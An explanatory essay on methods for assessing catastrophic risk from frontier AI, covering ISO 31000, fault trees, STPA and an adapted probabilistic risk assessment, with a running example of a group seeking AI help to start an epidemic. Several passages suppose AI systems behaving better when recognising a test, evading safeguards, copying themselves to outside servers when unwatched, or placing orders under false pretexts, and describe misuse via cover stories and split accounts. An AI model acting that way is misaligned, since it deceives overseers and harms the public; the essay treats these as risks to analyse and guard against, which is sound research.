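# New Risk Assessment Techniques for Catastrophic Risk from AI

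## What is risk assessment, and why is it said that AI needs techniques of its own?

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong in an activity, how likely it is, how bad it would be, and whether that is acceptable. Nuclear engineers do it for reactors, airlines for flights, banks for their portfolios, and biological laboratories for the pathogens they handle. Researchers and companies are now trying to do it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. The worry is about very large harms. Someone might use an AI system to carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, or developers might lose control of the system.

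Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO 31000, a guideline that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2018. It is meant for organisations of every kind and is not specific to AI. A new edition is in preparation, and a ballot on a committee draft opened on January 7, 2026, according to Serbia's national standards body (2026).

### Risk, risk source, likelihood and severity

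Suppose a small group wants to start an epidemic. Its members know some biology and have rented a laboratory, but they lack the experience to grow and spread a dangerous virus, so they ask a general-purpose AI system for advice.

ISO (2018) defines a risk source as an element that "alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to ...". The AI system's knowledge of virology, the group's intentions and a safety filter that lets disguised questions through are all risk sources, even though none of them starts an epidemic alone. An event is a change in circumstances, such as the filter failing or the group releasing the virus. The consequences are the illness and deaths that follow, and severity is how bad they are. Likelihood is the chance of all this happening within a stated period. The period matters because a one per cent chance per year is much higher than a one per cent chance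 per century. A risk scenario is a specified chain of events that leads from the sources to the harm.

There is less agreement on what "risk" means. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts two definitions. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. That effect can be good or bad, so the chance that a product launch wins customers also counts as a risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for writing safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the safety definition for frontier AI. It also fits the epidemic better, since most of the people who would die have nothing to do with the AI company's objectives.

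Multiplying an event's probability by its severity gives its expected toll. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would kill a million people. The expected toll is then 100 deaths a year, the same as for a hazard that reliably kills 100 people every year. Analysts can check their figure for the steady hazard against past deaths, but they have no such record for the epidemic until it happens, when it is too late for the estimate to be useful.

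### Identification, analysis, evaluation

ISO 31000 divides assessment into three steps. The first is identification, in which analysts look for risks and their sources. They can reason forwards from what the AI system can do, or backwards from the epidemic by repeatedly asking how it might come about. Either way, they should end up with a list of scenarios. In one, the group gets past the filter with a story about vaccine research. In another, it spreads its questions over a dozen accounts so that no single conversation looks alarming. In a third, it obtains a stolen copy of the model that has no filter.

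In the analysis step, they try to understand each scenario's causes, consequences and likelihood, and the controls against it. Only some of the questions they need to answer are about AI. They ask how many groups have such intentions, how much this one could have done with textbooks and a search engine, and how often the filter catches a disguised question. They also ask which laboratory steps beginners fail at even with good advice, and how far the virus would spread before health authorities contained it.

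Evaluation compares the result with the risk that the organisation is willing to take (its risk appetite) and able to bear (its risk tolerance). If analysts estimate a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable, and further analysis of viruses or filters won't settle it. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, assume that a company has already set its limits and leave how to set them to later research. Ziosi and colleagues put the choice of criteria into a planning stage before risk identification begins. Choosing the criteria first is useful because a company that picks its limit after seeing the estimate can pick one that the estimate satisfies.

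Strengthening the filter or withholding the model is treatment, also known as mitigation, rather than assessment. Treatment changes the risk, so the assessment has to start again. Koessler and Schuett want companies to assess risks both before they train a model and before they release it. They cite a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, academia and civil society in which 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment and 94% that they should do so before training.

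### How large is a catastrophe?

Most of this literature is about "catastrophic" risk, but the sources use the word for events of very different sizes. Koessler and Schuett use it "loosely" for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order, and they include human extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study that asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, sets the threshold at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things without a price, such as democratic norms.

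California's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a far lower threshold. Its definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The drafting history reveals no deep derivation for the figure of 50, and an analysis of an earlier version for the California State Assembly gives the figure as 100.

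If the group in the example succeeded on a small scale, killing 60 people and making few others ill, the attack would be a catastrophe under SB 53. On the five-point scale of Saeri and colleagues, it would be "substantial", two steps below "catastrophic", and it would be far smaller than anything Koessler and Schuett had in mind. Koessler and Schuett also describe a 2023 risk matrix by Khlaaf in which a single death is enough for the top category, and they suggest adding a "global" category above it.

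The thresholds also equate money with human harm at very different rates. SB 53 sets $1 billion beside 50 people, or $20 million for each person killed or seriously injured. The MIT study sets $100 billion beside a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in, one of their examples of a catastrophe with no dollar value, might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who gives some risk a ten per cent chance of catastrophe on this scale may be thinking of a financial loss in which nobody dies. So a probability of "catastrophe" means little without its threshold, and such probabilities from different sources are usually not comparable.

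### What Koessler and Schuett borrowed from other industries

The claim that AI needs its own risk assessment techniques draws heavily on a review that Koessler and Schuett wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The review concerns companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats humans at a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Koessler and Schuett suspected that these companies were neglecting methods that any risk manager in another industry would find obvious. They started with IEC 31010, a standard that catalogues assessment techniques, added others from guidelines and textbooks in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and consulted risk management experts, which gave them more than 100 techniques.

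Koessler and Schuett used four criteria to shorten the list. They dropped techniques that apply to businesses but not to society, including several financial measures, and they dropped techniques that neglect rare but extreme events. They also dropped methods for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because in 2023 they saw no routine task at an AI company that could cause a catastrophe if done badly. Finally, they excluded many methods for assessing hardware reliability, including fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of failed parts. They said that companies should reconsider the last two exclusions if circumstances change, for instance if employees begin routinely overseeing dangerous AI systems.

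They chose ten of the remaining techniques, preferring those that can handle complex interactions between events, combine the views of people with different knowledge, and give insight into future developments. They also leaned towards qualitative methods, reasoning that likelihoods are especially hard to estimate for AI catastrophes, which have never happened before and will probably not happen twice. They still thought companies should at least attempt to estimate them.

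| Technique | Step | What analysts do | Advice to companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario analysis | Identification | Develop several possible futures and search each for risks | Recommended |
| Fishbone method | Identification | Start from a harm and keep asking how it might occur | Recommended |
| Risk typologies and taxonomies | Identification | Sort known risks into categories and look for gaps | Strongly recommended |
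| Causal mapping | Analysis | Draw events and the influences between them | Recommended |
| Delphi technique | Analysis | Collect anonymous expert forecasts over several rounds | Strongly recommended |
| Cross-impact analysis | Analysis | Ask experts how each event would change the odds of the others | Encouraged |
| Bow tie analysis | Analysis | Chart an event's causes and consequences, with the controls on each | Recommended |
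| System-theoretic process analysis | Analysis | Study how a whole structure of controls could fail | Encouraged |
| Checklists | Evaluation | Answer set questions before a recurring decision | Encouraged |
| Risk matrices | Evaluation | Place risks on a grid of likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

Several of these have little evidence behind them, even in the industries they come from. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of the accuracy of cross-impact analysis, and little evidence that the futures described in scenario analyses come about. They found one study of the long-term accuracy of the Delphi technique, a 30-year forecasting exercise about the mental health profession in the United States, in which participants correctly predicted 14 of 18 scenarios. The selection is also somewhat inconsistent, because they rejected Monte Carlo simulation (running a model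 many times with random inputs) as a separate technique on the grounds that it understates rare extremes, yet included cross-impact analysis, which usually relies on it. They acknowledge this weakness.

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices, but a risk's rating can depend on how finely it is divided. For example, an epidemic caused by an AI-assisted attack with a virus might land near the top of the grid if it is entered as a single risk. If it is split into twenty variants by type of virus and method of release, each variant is unlikely and gets a modest rating, though the overall danger is the same. Koessler and Schuett therefore ask for a consistent level of detail.

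Koessler and Schuett never presented the ten techniques as enough. Among the limitations of their review, they wrote that other industries have all needed their own methods and that for AI too "techniques specifically tailored to the AI context will need to be developed". This is a judgement by analogy, since they did not try the ten techniques on an AI system and find that they failed. The reasoning behind their criteria provides most of the support for it. There is no record of past catastrophes to count, and the causes are technological, economic and political at once.

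Ziosi and colleagues make a related case three years later. They point out that most risk management standards for AI predate frontier AI and address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. An assessor can write down the intended use of a narrow system but cannot list every possible use and misuse of a general-purpose one. Ziosi and colleagues also observe, however, that established methods are still used comparatively little for frontier AI, and some of the problems they catalogue are failures to do what experts already agree on. A sceptic could fairly reply that companies should use the old techniques properly before anyone declares them inadequate. Koessler and Schuett would agree only in part, since they wanted companies to use the old techniques and develop new ones at the same time.

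### Why a capability is not yet a risk

Some techniques made for AI already existed in 2023, but Koessler and Schuett left them out because their subject was general methods. The main one they left out was the evaluation of dangerous capabilities and propensities, which tests what an AI system can do, especially anything dangerous, and what it tends to do when it has the choice. Before releasing GPT-4 and Claude, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Alignment Research Center, an outside organisation, early access to test whether the models could replicate on their own and acquire resources. Koessler and Schuett thought that companies should use such evaluations alongside the ten borrowed techniques.

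An evaluation of this kind measures a risk source. Suppose an AI system answers difficult questions about growing viruses as well as a specialist does. Knowing this is useful but leaves most of the analysis undone. The group in the rented laboratory gets nothing from the system if only ten vetted employees can use it, but can have it the same day if the company publishes the model for anyone to download. The test score is the same in both cases. The score also doesn't measure how much the group gains over what it could have found without AI, a difference researchers call uplift. SB 53 includes a version of this comparison in its definition, which excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model.

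In practice, it is often hard to separate a risk from its source. Saeri and colleagues list "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" as one of their 24 risks, alongside a separate entry for weapons and cyberattacks, and they grant that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. Koessler and Schuett often treat sources as intermediate risks, since every source has sources of its own. There is a good practical reason to do this, because a company can test for a capability this week but cannot observe an epidemic that has not happened. However, it would be a mistake to treat the test result as the likelihood of the harm.

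The risk of losing control of an AI system depends partly on how the system behaves, which a test of capability alone doesn't measure. Such a test would give the same score to two systems that could copy themselves to an outside server, even if one never tried to and the other tried whenever nobody was watching.

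## Where do the techniques of other industries stop working?

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. They break the accident into smaller failures that have happened many times, such as a stuck valve or a failed pump, find out how often each occurs, and combine the figures. If this method worked for frontier AI, the lack of past catastrophes would matter much less.

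It is modeled on the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), that study was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system.

### How event trees and fault trees work

An event tree runs forwards from something going wrong. Suppose a pipe breaks in a reactor and cooling water escapes. Engineers draw a fork for each thing that might stop the accident from getting worse. The emergency cooling either works or fails. If it fails, the core melts, and then the containment building either holds or leaks. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome. To find how often an outcome occurs, engineers multiply the frequency of pipe breaks by the probability of each branch along the path.

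Engineers use a fault tree to find the probabilities that the event tree needs. They put a failure at the top, here "emergency cooling fails", and work backwards through its possible causes until they reach parts whose failure rates they know. Suppose the reactor has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and both draw from one tank. Cooling fails if pump A and pump B fail, or if the tank is empty. The "and" and the "or" are the tree's logic gates. Engineers call the two sets of failures (both pumps, or the tank alone) minimal cut sets, because each is just enough to cause the failure at the top.

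Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 uses and the tank is empty once in a million uses. If the pumps fail independently, their probabilities multiply, so both fail together once in a million uses. Cooling fails if both pumps fail or the tank is empty. Small probabilities joined by an "or" roughly add up, so cooling fails about twice in a million uses. If the pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the containment leaks in one meltdown out of ten, the reactor releases radioactive material about once in five billion years on average, which is too rare for anyone to have measured directly.

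Regulators can then compare such a figure with a limit. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The trees also help engineers decide what to fix. In the example, adding a third pump would do little good while all the pumps depend on the same tank.

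### When safeguards fail together

The result depends heavily on the pumps failing independently. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that also stops the other pump, such as a flood or a mistake that one mechanic made on both. Pump A still fails once in 1,000 uses, but the two pumps now fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times more often than before. The frequency of a radioactive release rises about fiftyfold, to roughly 1 in 100 million per year. Engineers who tested the pumps one at a time would not notice the change, because each pump is as reliable as before.

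Engineers are familiar with common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi flooded backup generators that were each meant to work if the others failed. In the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgages that lenders had treated as largely separate risks defaulted together. An engineer who knows of a shared cause can add it to the fault tree as a separate event. It is harder to think of the cause in the first place and to know what share of failures it accounts for.

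For AI safeguards that share could be large. A company might protect a service with a filter that blocks dangerous questions and a monitor that reviews conversations afterwards. If both are versions of the same AI model, a cover story about vaccine research that gets past the filter may well get past the monitor. The company could measure how often each one misses a dangerous conversation and still not know how often both miss the same one. (A similar problem arises when analysts combine several uncertain estimates in a risk model.)

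Safeguards can also weaken together over time. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied an imaginary but typical AI company that uses AI agents to write its own code. A single set of company policies determines what the agents may do, how strictly people review their work and what triggers an alert. Staff who want to work faster have sensible reasons to loosen each of these a little. After some months the company still has several safeguards on paper, but all of them are weaker. This mechanism is plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that it happens at any real company. Finding out how common it is would require companies' own records.

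### Four more assumptions

Independence is often the assumption that people mention first, but fault trees and event trees rely on at least four others.

Fault trees rely on someone listing the ways a system can fail, so they contain only the failures their makers thought of. The list is manageable for a pump, but Jackson and colleagues argue that it is not for large language models, which operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A wrong answer, for example, may look just like a correct one. Hazard and operability studies, a technique from the chemical industry, have the same problem. Analysts take a quantity such as the flow through a pipe and apply guidewords to it, such as "no", "more" and "less". More flow than intended has a clear meaning in a chemical plant, but it is much less clear what quantity should replace flow for a general-purpose assistant, or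 how much of it anyone intended.

Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system can fail, but the same is true of ordinary software. Attackers keep finding new bugs in operating systems, for example. But a payroll program has a specification that lets an accountant tell whether it has failed, while a general-purpose AI system has no comparable specification for most of what people do with it. Some researchers are adapting probabilistic risk assessment to AI by making the search for hazards more systematic. This helps them find more hazards but cannot guarantee that they find them all.

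Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that the assumption of known failure rates already fails for ordinary software. Hardware wears out or breaks at random, so engineers can run a thousand pumps and count the failures. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design. A program with a certain bug fails whenever the conditions for that bug occur, and every copy fails in the same way, so installing a second copy as a backup doesn't help. Khlaaf therefore considers fault trees unsuitable for AI systems, along with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list how each part of a system could fail.

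A systematic failure can still have a rate if the conditions that trigger it occur at random. A company can send its filter 10,000 disguised questions and count how many get through. This test is useful, but the result depends on the questions used, and people who want to misuse the system will choose their own. Loss of control is even harder to quantify. Carlucci and colleagues note that the historical rate of catastrophic cases is zero, that no established scheme exists for dividing such a case into steps, and that tests of propensity are too immature to supply the missing numbers. A count of zero doesn't mean that the probability is zero, and it gives an analyst little to put in a fault tree.

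Traditional hazard analysis works best on systems that do not learn, adapt or develop new capabilities, according to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). A reactor's cooling system may change little in decades, but an AI company can replace the model behind a service overnight, while the service's monitoring alerts are still based on the old model's behaviour.

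Other industries also face rapid change. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a commentary from AI Frontiers, observes that a new model every few months can make earlier risk calculations obsolete, but also that a financial firm can lose millions in seconds. The comparison is fair for speed, but a trading firm can use market prices to recalculate its losses throughout the day, while an AI company has no continuous measure of how much its latest model would help someone build a weapon.

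Other industries' techniques for assessing components such as pumps rely on the component having no aims of its own, so it behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. An AI system, however, might behave better during a test if it recognised the test, and it might work around a safeguard that blocked one of its goals.

An opponent changes how the probability of failure has to be calculated. Suppose a disguised question chosen at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a filter. Someone who tries 1,000 different disguises has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. The probability that the filter fails therefore depends on how hard the opponent tries and what the opponent learns from each attempt, as well as on the filter.

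Security engineers have defended against opponents for decades, so much of their experience should carry over to people misusing AI. Loss of control is less familiar, because the opponent may be the AI system that the company relies on to do its work, and perhaps to write or check the safeguards too. The nearest human case is a dishonest employee. Barrett and colleagues find this comparison somewhat encouraging, because organisations routinely supervise people who may deceive them and whose minds they cannot inspect, but they add that an AI system's speed and the scale on which it could deceive may make it a different kind of problem.

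### STPA: looking for unsafe commands

Fault trees can include human mistakes and outside events as well as broken parts, but they only describe accidents in which something fails. Safety engineers developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for accidents that can happen even when every part works as intended. It is one of the ten techniques that Koessler and Schuett chose for AI companies. Analysts who use it study control actions, which are the commands a person, team or program uses to influence something else, and ask when each command would be unsafe.

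*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out the method's four stages for AI. The group in the rented laboratory again serves as an example.

1. Analysts write down the losses that they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. The loss here is the deaths in the epidemic. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. One such state would be that the AI service is giving detailed help to people who are planning an attack.

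2. They draw the control structure. The company's abuse team can suspend accounts, and the filter's alerts tell the team what is going on in the service. Managers set the team's rules and budget, and regulators stand above the managers.

3. They go through every command and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe. The team might fail to suspend the group's account. It might suspend the wrong one, such as that of a hospital laboratory in the middle of an outbreak. It might act too late, when the group already has its answers, or for too short a time, so that the group is back the next day. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, require each entry to state who gives the command, what the command is, how it goes wrong, in what circumstances, and which hazard follows.

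4. They work out why the unsafe command might occur. Perhaps the alerts wait in a queue, or a manager has to approve every suspension. Or perhaps the team sees one conversation at a time and misses a group that uses a dozen accounts.

In the case of the dozen accounts, the filter, the alerts and the team all work as intended, so an engineer who began by listing broken parts could easily miss the problem. The remedy is a new requirement, for example that the company must be able to connect accounts that belong together. STPA can therefore deal with slow decisions, commercial pressure and dependence between safeguards, and analysts can use it without knowing any failure rates.

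There is some evidence that STPA is worth the effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in existing services. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, not frontier AI. Mylius also applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for an AI agent inside a company, and found technical, human and organisational causes of failure that the sketch had not spelled out. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes, so the result supports systematic analysis in general more than STPA in particular.

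Barrett and colleagues list AI-related prompts for the fourth stage of STPA. One describes an AI system whose goals differ from those its designers intended, and which obeys commands only when they don't interfere with those goals. STPA can therefore include a component with its own goals, but analysts who write down this scenario still don't know how likely it is or how to prevent it. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether the method extends to AI that is far more capable than people. If such a system were uncontrollable, there would be no effective control structure to draw. They reply that discovering this before building the system would be valuable. That seems right, but it assumes that the analysts would recognise an uncontrollable system from a diagram.

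Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to their imaginary company. They did not use fault trees, event trees or bow tie analysis (which Koessler and Schuett had recommended), partly because these methods assume a clear triggering event, and people might lose control of AI gradually, without one. They also found that the documents AI companies publish describe several important duties, including assessing catastrophic risk, without saying who carries them out. A company may well have someone in charge of each duty, but an outsider cannot check.

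STPA's most important limitation is that it doesn't estimate likelihood. An analyst can finish with a long list of unsafe commands and still not know whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million per year, so the result can't be compared with a regulator's limit. Carlucci and colleagues decided not to rank their findings because the public record contains too little information to support estimates. They also expect that different analysts would draw different control structures from the same documents. Barrett and colleagues add that no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, can guarantee that its list is complete. One of the related methods that Carlucci and colleagues used assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it doesn't cover an AI system that deliberately evades its safeguards.

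### Is the trouble that companies neglect the old techniques?

Some safety engineers blame these difficulties on the way companies build and sell AI. They think it is a mistake to conclude that risk assessment needs new techniques, because the companies created the problem that they say the old techniques can't solve.

Khlaaf bases the argument on the operational design domain, a term from automated driving for the specific conditions in which a vehicle should work properly, such as the type of road, the weather and the speed. Engineers can look for hazards within those limits and judge how serious they are. AI companies offer general models without such limits, and Khlaaf argues that these models have too many possible uses for anyone to assess the risks. Khlaaf would have the companies state the limits first, and then build on established standards for whole systems, such as MIL-STD-882E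 from the US Department of Defense. The argument implies that if nobody can assess a system, nobody should deploy it until someone has narrowed its use, just as a regulator would be unlikely to license a reactor whose designer said it had too many possible failures to list.

Khlaaf also objects to how AI researchers use the word "safety". Many of them mean alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals and values. In engineering, a system that does exactly what its designers intended is still unsafe if that behaviour harms other people. A company that has shown its system to be well aligned would therefore still need to do a risk assessment.

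Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups have taken terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and removed much of their meaning. They contrast this with the approach of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Starr suggested an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths per year per million people, roughly the level that people accept in everyday life. He thought that in a democracy experts should estimate the risk, while the public and its representatives decide how much is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now both estimate the risk and decide how much of it is acceptable.

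This is a serious objection to letting companies choose their own limits, but it is less relevant to measuring the risk once a legislature has set a limit. Khlaaf and Myers West focus mainly on military systems and critical infrastructure, and they regard the existential risks that AI companies talk about as speculative, so they do not try to estimate them.

AI Frontiers makes the same criticism in a friendlier way. AI risk changes quickly, usually involves an adversary, is very broad, and falls on society more than on the company. Finance, cybersecurity, general corporate risk management and environmental regulation each have experience with one of these features. Banks make someone responsible for each type of risk, and these people meet regularly to share information. Large firms have both internal and external auditors. Cybersecurity analysts use a framework called FAIR to split a risk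 into the attacker's strength and the quality of the defences. AI companies could adopt all of these practices without waiting for new research.

AI Frontiers acknowledges that no other single field has all four traits, which limits how much the precedents prove. A technique that accounts for an adversary may still depend on the adversary changing slowly. For example, FAIR was designed for human attackers with fairly stable abilities, according to Jackson and colleagues, and it doesn't account for AI systems that act as attackers themselves or whose skills improve rapidly. The practices that transfer most easily are about who is responsible and who checks their work. They would make an assessment more honest but would not supply the missing failure rates.

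The two camps disagree less than they first seem to. Khlaaf agrees that fault trees do not suit AI, and proposes a new way of classifying the operating conditions of AI systems. Mylius, like Carlucci and colleagues, is applying methods from other industries. The camps mainly disagree about what should happen while researchers are still working out how to assess general-purpose systems, and in particular whether companies may release them before then.

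Khlaaf's operational design domain works best against accidents. A bank that uses an AI system to sort invoices can state that purpose, test the system on invoices and block everything else. The approach is weaker against misuse, because the group in the rented laboratory will ignore the stated purpose. The AI company can enforce the limits with a filter, but then somebody has to assess the filter. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, it can't enforce the limits at all. Stating them is still worthwhile, because the assessor then knows which uses the safeguards have to prevent.

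### Missing science, conflicting frameworks and neglect

Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems of frontier AI risk management into three types, which helps show how much of the complaint about neglect is justified. Some problems exist because researchers lack a scientific or technical consensus, and others because frontier AI or the practices around it conflict with established frameworks. The rest are failures to apply what experts already agree on.

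One gap in the science is how well AI safeguards work. In older industries, engineers know roughly how well a safeguard works because they have used it for years. Many AI safeguards are recent, and some have never been tested in the real world for a sustained period, so an assessor can list them all and still not know how much protection they give. Another gap is how much access outside assessors should have. Tests that look only at a system's answers can miss risks, but giving assessors access to a model's inner workings makes theft or disclosure more likely. Experts have not agreed on how to balance these risks.

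Established frameworks fit AI poorly when companies search for possible accidents. Risk management standards recommend learning from incidents in similar systems, but many databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and may favour the incidents that attract the most public attention. A company could follow the standards faithfully and still miss the events that matter most, because those events have no precedent.

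Some of the remaining gaps come from neglect. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. The frameworks are less systematic about who has access to the model, which tools it can use and where it operates, although all of these affect the risk. Independent review has also been neglected. Studies of early AI audits found that developers often chose and paid the assessor, decided what the assessor would examine and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Financial auditors have long dealt with such conflicts of interest. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, regulators who rotate the auditors, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Enforcing these arrangements would be difficult, but it would not require a better science of AI.

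During planning, a company states what its system is for, how people might misuse it and how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues list ten open problems at this stage and attribute five to conflict with established frameworks, five to poor application and none to missing science. In their chapters on risk identification and risk analysis, they attribute fewer problems to poor application than to either missing science or conflict with established frameworks. Khlaaf's criticism is therefore strongest at the planning stage, and new techniques are more clearly necessary once a company has to identify the dangers and estimate them.

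These counts are only a rough guide, because the type of a problem depends on how one words the question. Ziosi and colleagues classify failing to consider foreseeable misuse as poor application, and failing to identify unprecedented events as a conflict with existing frameworks. A new kind of AI-assisted attack could fit either category, depending on whether someone should have foreseen it.

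## How can dangers nobody has listed be found?

An analyst can give a probability only to an event that someone has thought of, and nobody can list every use and misuse of a general-purpose AI system. Catalogues of AI risks help, but it is hard to tell how much they cover. For example, Jackson and colleagues point out that the MIT AI Risk Repository contains many overlapping entries.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) contrasts frontier AI with a new drug. Doctors who suspect that a drug harms the liver already know what liver damage looks like and how to measure it, so they only need to find out how often the drug causes it. Analysts of frontier AI may not know what harms to look for. The past can also mislead them, because people tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which the essayist Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

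Lists of dangers sometimes omit ones that are easy to imagine. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional threats about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) ones. If an AI system helped terrorists plan a bombing with conventional explosives that killed 100 people, the attack would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because conventional explosives are not CBRN weapons and humans carried out the attack. A more systematic search should catch dangers that specialists already understand, but it is less clear whether it can catch those that nobody has conceived of.

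### Searching a system part by part

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose searching an AI system and its surroundings piece by piece. Like nuclear engineers, they split a disaster into steps and estimate each one, but they do not depend on past failure rates. They choose breadth over depth, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

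Assessors start with four groups of features, which Wisakanto and colleagues call aspects. Capabilities are things the AI system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is the information it has about a subject, such as virology. Affordances are the connections and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access or a company's payment account. Impact domains are who or what is harmed, whether individuals, society or the biosphere. Each group branches into narrower ones and finally into particular dangers. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the upper branches to cover everything, but the particular dangers are only examples. Assessors have to add their own, using incident databases, catalogues of cyberattack methods, advice from specialists and suggestions from language models.

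Assessors do a bottleneck analysis for each aspect. They imagine that it reaches the highest level plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider both an AI system that does something dangerous well and one that does something useful badly. More thorough assessments also cover pairs of aspects, since knowledge of virology and access to a payment account might be more dangerous together than apart. Larger combinations are too numerous to check one by one (thirty aspects make 435 pairs but 4,060 groups of three), so Wisakanto and colleagues rely on known threats and brainstorming to find the important ones.

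### One scenario from start to finish

The small group in the rented laboratory shows how this search might uncover a new danger. Suppose the AI system can send emails and pay invoices. An assessor who imagines this affordance at its most effective might realize that the system could hire a commercial laboratory to do the difficult work, giving a false reason for the order, so that the group would no longer need the skill it lacks. An assessor who thinks only about what the system knows might miss this scenario and be reassured by the group's inexperience.

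The assessor first traces this scenario forwards. The group gives the AI agent its task, the agent places the order, the laboratory fills it without a safety review, and the group releases the virus. Then the assessor works backwards from the epidemic, asking who could have produced the virus. If it was neither the group nor a hired laboratory, it might have been a skilled accomplice whom the agent found online. The forward chain did not include this scenario.

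To estimate the likelihood of a scenario, assessors estimate its steps and combine them. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | capability exists) × P(harm occurs | capability misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that the system can arrange such an order convincingly. If it can, there is a 1 per cent chance that some group tries this within a year, and if a group tries, there is a 10 per cent chance that it causes an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people. The chance of such an epidemic by this route is then 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000 per year.

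The conditions in the formula matter because an assessor who based the 1 per cent on past attempts could easily set it too low. Nobody could hand the work to an AI agent when those attempts were made. The formula also needs changing for loss of control, which doesn't require anyone to misuse the system. The assessor would instead need the probability that the system acts against its developers' wishes, which depends on its propensities.

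Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to choose bands instead of exact figures. There are nine bands for likelihood, from at least 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a trillion, and six for severity. Bands reduce false precision, but a single band can still be too narrow. If the 1 per cent and the 10 per cent in the example could each be ten times too high or too low, the result could lie anywhere between 1 in 20 and 1 in 200,000. Wisakanto and colleagues leave formal error bars to later research.

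Team members make their estimates separately, compare their reasons where they disagree, and keep the highest estimate that survives the discussion. A spreadsheet then produces a report card with the highest risk level in each group of aspects. Using the highest level keeps an average from hiding a grave danger, but, as with risk matrices, a large danger spread over many scenarios can look modest. The spreadsheet also counts the scenarios at each level, so a careful reader could notice such a danger.

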